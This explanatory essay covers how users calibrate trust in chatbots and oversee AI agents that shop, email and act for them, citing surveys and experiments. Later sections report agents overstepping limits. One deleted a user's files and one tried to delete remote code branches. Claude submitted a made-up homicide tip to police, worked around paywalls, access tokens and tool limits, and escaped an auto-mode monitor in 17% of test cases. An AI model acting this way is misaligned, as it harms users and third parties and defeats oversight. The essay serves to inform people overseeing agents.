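Memory is especially confusing because it works differently within a conversation and between conversations. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that a party has moved from Saturday to Sunday. The correction affects the rest of that conversation, but it carries over to her next conversation only if the product saves it. The correction doesn't change the trained model, although the company may use her conversation to train a later model.

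### After a hallucination

Some people also revise their expectations when they notice that a model's statement is false. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one.

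Many users said they decided case by case whether to check. About half said they checked some answers, 38% all and 11% none. One person had gone back to ordinary web search, while another had become more suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Trusting a chatbot as much as before can be sensible after an error, since someone who already expected occasional errors learns little from seeing one.

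One participant trusted ChatGPT 100% when a mistake didn't matter, and 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. This works as a rule for when to check an answer, but not as an estimate of how often ChatGPT is right, because an answer doesn't become less accurate when more depends on it.

The survey recorded what people said about themselves only once, between December 2024 and January 2025, so it can't show how long a bad experience affects what people do. Some said they checked everything but admitted accepting summaries without question. Others lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example of a hallucination.

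### Stating the limits

Chatbot companies could tell users about a model's limits before they start using it. A general notice that AI makes mistakes adds little, because most people already know this. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results. *Verification Learning Theory* predicts that any effect of a general notice will fade as users see the model give correct answers, whereas they might learn something from a specific error rate.

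Even accurate information about how often an AI is right may not change how people use it. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21" for each image. Information about the AI's accuracy improved some of people's beliefs about how often it was right, but did not meaningfully change how they used its recommendations.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest showing abilities such as web access with icons or a standard list beside the chat, including common features that the product lacks. Asking the chatbot itself is less reliable, as the user with the reminder might have discovered, so a record of the tools used for each answer could also help, provided that the software creates it and not the model. If the record showed no web search, Anna would know that the chatbot hadn't just read the council's rules, even if it claimed it had. She couldn't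 tell from the record whether the chatbot had understood a page it did open. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test any of these designs.

### Practice

Feedback helped students in Jones and colleagues' study recognize a bad adviser, but learning which tasks to hand over is harder. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 chances to assign a mathematics problem to a person or an AI and see whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both the problems that people find easy and those they find hard, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones.

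Participants then chose whether people or the AI would answer ten problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants chose the better split and 34% gave the AI everything. Among participants randomly assigned to see the same AI as a plain "black box", 73% chose the better split and 15% gave the AI everything. So feedback worked better when the AI seemed less like a person, though there were only 117 participants and the final choice involved the same kinds of problems as the practice.

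A quicker method is to tell people where a model tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether a type of question is worth teaching:

coverage = errors on this type / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors on this type / right answers on this type

A warning about a type of question with low coverage prevents few mistakes, and a warning about a type with a low error ratio leads people to distrust many right answers. The researchers required an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least one in three questions of that type wrong.

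They then asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 questions, taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people became better at predicting the model's failures. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied warnings to the wrong questions.

The result is promising, but the test was weak. The questions were the same both times, everyone took the lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. In an earlier experiment with the same descriptions, teaching didn't help people answer more questions correctly with AI. Both results can be true, because Anna may learn that a chatbot is bad at tax questions and still not know the answer herself.

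### Lessons about AI

General lessons have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school students to read about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text didn't reduce this share, but it made students ignore more of the right recommendations.

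Teaching people what to do may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared 76 middle-school students who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. The workshop explained why models fail and taught habits such as adding context and asking follow-up questions. In science tasks, the trained students asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%) and accepted fewer vague prompts. But they weren't clearly better at telling vague prompts from specific ones, and the study didn't test whether the habits lasted or carried over to other subjects.

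Teaching users can also change what the model does. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items for a survival task, discussed the ranking with an AI and then made a final decision. When people started with a poor ranking, the AI gave poorer advice. Training people to write prompts that discourage flattery made the AI repeat fewer of their mistakes, but it still repeated some.

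People can still be misled by bad advice after longer training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those randomly assigned to receive ChatGPT suggestions with serious errors reasoned significantly worse about their cases than those who received correct suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

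Higher scores on AI literacy questionnaires aren't good evidence of better judgement either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training. They reported higher AI literacy than a control group of 133, but trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

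### When the model changes

What Anna learns about a chatbot applies to one version of it. In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem worth warning GPT-3.5 users about, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o they found only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned all five warnings and then switched to GPT-4o would have avoided using it for at least four types of problem that it solved more than two thirds of the time. An update can also make a model worse at something, as happened with GPT-6.2 Sol on questions about code.

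Subscriptions add to the confusion. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run code in 2023, only paying subscribers could turn it on at first. If a friend with a paid plan told Anna that ChatGPT could run her budget program, she might have found that it couldn't on her own account, even though their screens looked almost the same.

Some products also choose a model for each request, or switch to a smaller one when the user reaches a limit. Suppose Anna's chatbot sends four fifths of her questions to a model that is wrong 2% of the time and the rest to one that is wrong 12% of the time. If the screen doesn't show which model answered, she can learn only the average error rate, 4%. For questions like the one about her marquee, a £5 call is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 3.1%, so she should phone after every answer. If each answer were labelled with the model that gave it, she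 would need to phone only after answers from the weaker model. Over 100 such questions, this would save her 80 calls and about £144, after allowing for the mistakes she would miss.

After an update or a change of plan, Anna can quickly test whether a chatbot can do a particular task. To find out whether it can open web pages, she could put an invented word on the party's page and ask the chatbot what the word is. She should also retest things that an older version couldn't do. Checking how reliably it answers takes far longer. For her permit question, she would need 95 correct answers, all from the model she is using now.

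## How should people oversee a model that acts for them?

Agents can buy, send, book and edit things for a user. If a chatbot recommends the wrong lanterns for Anna's street party, she can ignore the answer, but if an agent orders them, the shop has her money before she notices the mistake. Anna can easily reverse some actions, such as a new calendar entry, but she can't take back an email that gave 80 neighbours the wrong date.

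Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Claude itself did the classifying, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. A low rate per action can also add up over a long job. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action 55% of the time. (In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs.)

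### What agents can reach

OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that take on ongoing tasks and also offer help without being asked. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

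Users of Meta's AI agent, Muse, can connect it to apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home devices, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. They can let it read an app but not change anything, or limit its permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026)). A separate program called Sentinel then allows each action, blocks it or asks the user.

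Wider access makes an agent more useful, but also lets it do more damage. A Meta executive told Engadget that users have to get "more and more comfortable" with giving access to Muse, the company's AI agent (*Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). Axios reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave a different agent, OpenClaw, access to her email and then said it had deleted files from her Mac. An agent can also come across a web page with hidden instructions meant to take control of it. Such a page can't make the agent send messages from an email account the user hasn't connected.

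### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose Anna wants 40 red paper lanterns by Friday for a party on Saturday. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for things, is available only in the United States, so imagine she has a similar service.

Anna starts by setting limits. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, a category or a period of time. Anna might allow up to £80 for party supplies until Friday. This would cap her loss at £80, but the agent could still spend most of it on the wrong lanterns. She should also check that the shop accepts agents, because some businesses block them. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

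The agent then proposes a plan to search three shops, compare prices and order the cheapest lanterns. Anna sees that the plan doesn't mention delivery, so she adds that the price must include it and that the lanterns must arrive by Friday. Changes are easiest to make at this point because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

Before paying, the agent asks Anna to approve the order. ChatGPT Wallet currently requires this for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. Anna should also check the colour, the delivery date and the shop's web address, because her fingerprint confirms only that she approved the order, even if it contains a mistake.

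Anna could also watch the agent work, since some agents, including Muse, use a browser she can see. She might notice it choosing white lanterns or ticking a box for a monthly subscription. But if she watches the whole search, she might as well buy the lanterns herself. Watching makes more sense the first time she gives an agent this kind of task, or when it reaches the payment page of an unfamiliar shop.

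If she sees the agent tick the subscription box, she can interrupt it before it pays, but this doesn't undo its earlier steps. If the agent has already created an account, the shop still has her email address.

If white lanterns arrive anyway, Anna can try to return them, but she may have to pay the postage, and red replacements may not arrive before Saturday. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each purchase and preserves card protections for "eligible disputes" (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)). An order that Anna approved without noticing the colour may not be eligible.

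### When a bad plan looks good

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people's involvement improves an agent's work. In this experiment, led from Delft University of Technology, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the original plans were correct and three were flawed.

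About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Within each half, some could also approve, correct or replace each action, while others had to accept whatever the agent did. The table shows how often the agent got the right result:

| | Agent acted alone | User could step in at each action |
|---|---|---|
| User couldn't edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

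These overall differences were not statistically significant, but involvement clearly helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

People were poor at recognizing flawed plans. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones as often as correct ones, 87% of the time when the published figures are averaged. One participant left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine". Some of this trust was reasonable, though, because the researchers judged plans against their own list of the right actions, and a plan they considered flawed could still work. When the agent followed the flawed plan on its own, it still paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of cases.

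In a currency task, however, the flaw in the plan usually led to the wrong result. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. When people couldn't edit the plan, the agent always left out a transaction. Approving each action didn't help, because the missing transaction never came up for approval and people couldn't add a step. Even when people could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% got the right result.

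Editing could also damage a good plan. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when people weren't involved and 75% of the time when they could edit the plan but not step in later. Stepping in later was more useful for the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, success rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the agent's actions, though most of them still missed the error.

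Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, but it didn't make them better at judging whether the result was right. Current agents would probably make fewer mistakes than this one. The participants were working with requests that someone else had written, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. Anna knows what she wants and would have more reason to look closely. To find missing steps, she can compare the plan with her own list of what the agent has to do, instead of judging whether it looks sensible.

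People in the experiment couldn't change the plan after the agent had started. In Magentic-UI (2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, the user and the agent write the plan together, and the user can still pause the agent later, give it new directions or take over its browser. Magentic-UI also asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse.

### How experienced users oversee an agent

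Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily, and those with more experience more often let them act without approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

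Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This fits the figures, but people who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse when the agent next asks for permission. Those who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

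People sometimes interrupt an agent without having caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many errors users missed or whether they interrupted in time.

Anna should be careful about copying these habits, because she can't unsend an email the way a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. Timing is also a problem. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which could be long enough for a shopping agent to place an order. About one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch an agent for that long.

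An agent can also stop to ask questions on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. But it can ask needless questions or fail to ask when it should, so Anna can't assume that an agent has understood her just because it keeps working.

### When approving becomes a habit

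Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those actions may be fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But when "yes" is nearly always the right answer, careful reading rarely changes the outcome and every request delays the work, so people gradually stop paying attention. This problem is known as approval fatigue. Meta's executives gave a similar reason for not having Muse ask about every small action.

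The alternative is to ask only about actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. This saves attention, but the software may fail to ask about something that matters. Let *r* be the share of harmful actions that the software refers to the user, *s* the share of those that the user stops when requests are rare, and *a* the share of all harmful actions that the user stops when the agent asks every time. Asking selectively stops more harmful actions when

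*r* × *s* > *a*.

Anthropic has measured something close to *r*. In Claude Code's auto mode, another model decides whether to block risky actions, so the user doesn't have to approve them. In tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Suppose Anna's agent misses the same share, so it refers 83% of harmful actions to her. If she stops 80% of those, they stop about 66% of harmful actions together. The agent could instead ask her about every action. If the constant requests wore her down until she stopped only 40% of the harmful ones, asking selectively would be much better. But if she could stay alert enough to stop 80%, asking every time would be safer. The 83% is a rough estimate from a test of just 52 cases, and the 80% and 40% are assumptions. Anthropic likewise recommends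 auto mode to people who would otherwise skip approvals, but not as a replacement for careful review when the stakes are high.

For Anna, the choice could look like this:

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Search shops and fill a basket | She empties the basket | Don't ask |
| Add a calendar entry | She deletes it | Don't ask, but keep a record |
| Order lanterns for £62 | She returns them and may pay postage | Ask, or approve in advance within a limit |
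| Email 80 neighbours | She can only send a correction | Ask every time |
| Delete photos of last year's party | She may lose them for good | Ask every time, or give no access |

The email costs nothing to send, so a spending limit wouldn't stop it. A limit should apply to the total as well as to each order, because ten £8 orders cost as much as one £80 order.

Current products offer some of these choices. Before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, the user may be able to refuse the action, allow it once, allow future low-risk actions or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions (OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). "Always allow" could suit Anna's calendar but not her email. If she allows low-risk actions, she depends on the software to identify which actions are low-risk.

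### What an instruction leaves open

Anna still needs most of these checks even if she writes her instructions carefully, because an agent can interpret anything vague in them too broadly. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If Anna asks an agent to "tidy up my party emails", it might delete the receipts she needs for the council.

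A list of forbidden actions can also leave gaps. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)). On a page about an unsolved murder, Claude used a police form to send an invented tip that it had seen someone near the scene. The police flagged the tip as spam and didn't investigate.

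Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases that clearer wording would not have prevented. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic found these cases in its own tests and internal work and described their real-world impact as minimal. They show that an agent may treat a barrier as a problem to solve, though not how often consumer agents do so.

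Anna can reduce the risk by specifying what the agent may do instead of listing everything it may not. For the lanterns, she could write: "Search these three shops and fill a basket, then stop and ask me before you submit anything." She should back this up with the product's settings, by leaving her email disconnected and requiring approval for payments. If the agent misreads her prompt, it would still have to get past a separate control to use an account it has no access to.

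Anna should also read the agent's record of its actions while there is still time to correct any mistakes. Muse keeps such a record, according to Gear Live (2026). The false tip dated from July 18, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If Anna checks the lantern order on the evening the agent places it, she may still have time to cancel it before the shop ships it.
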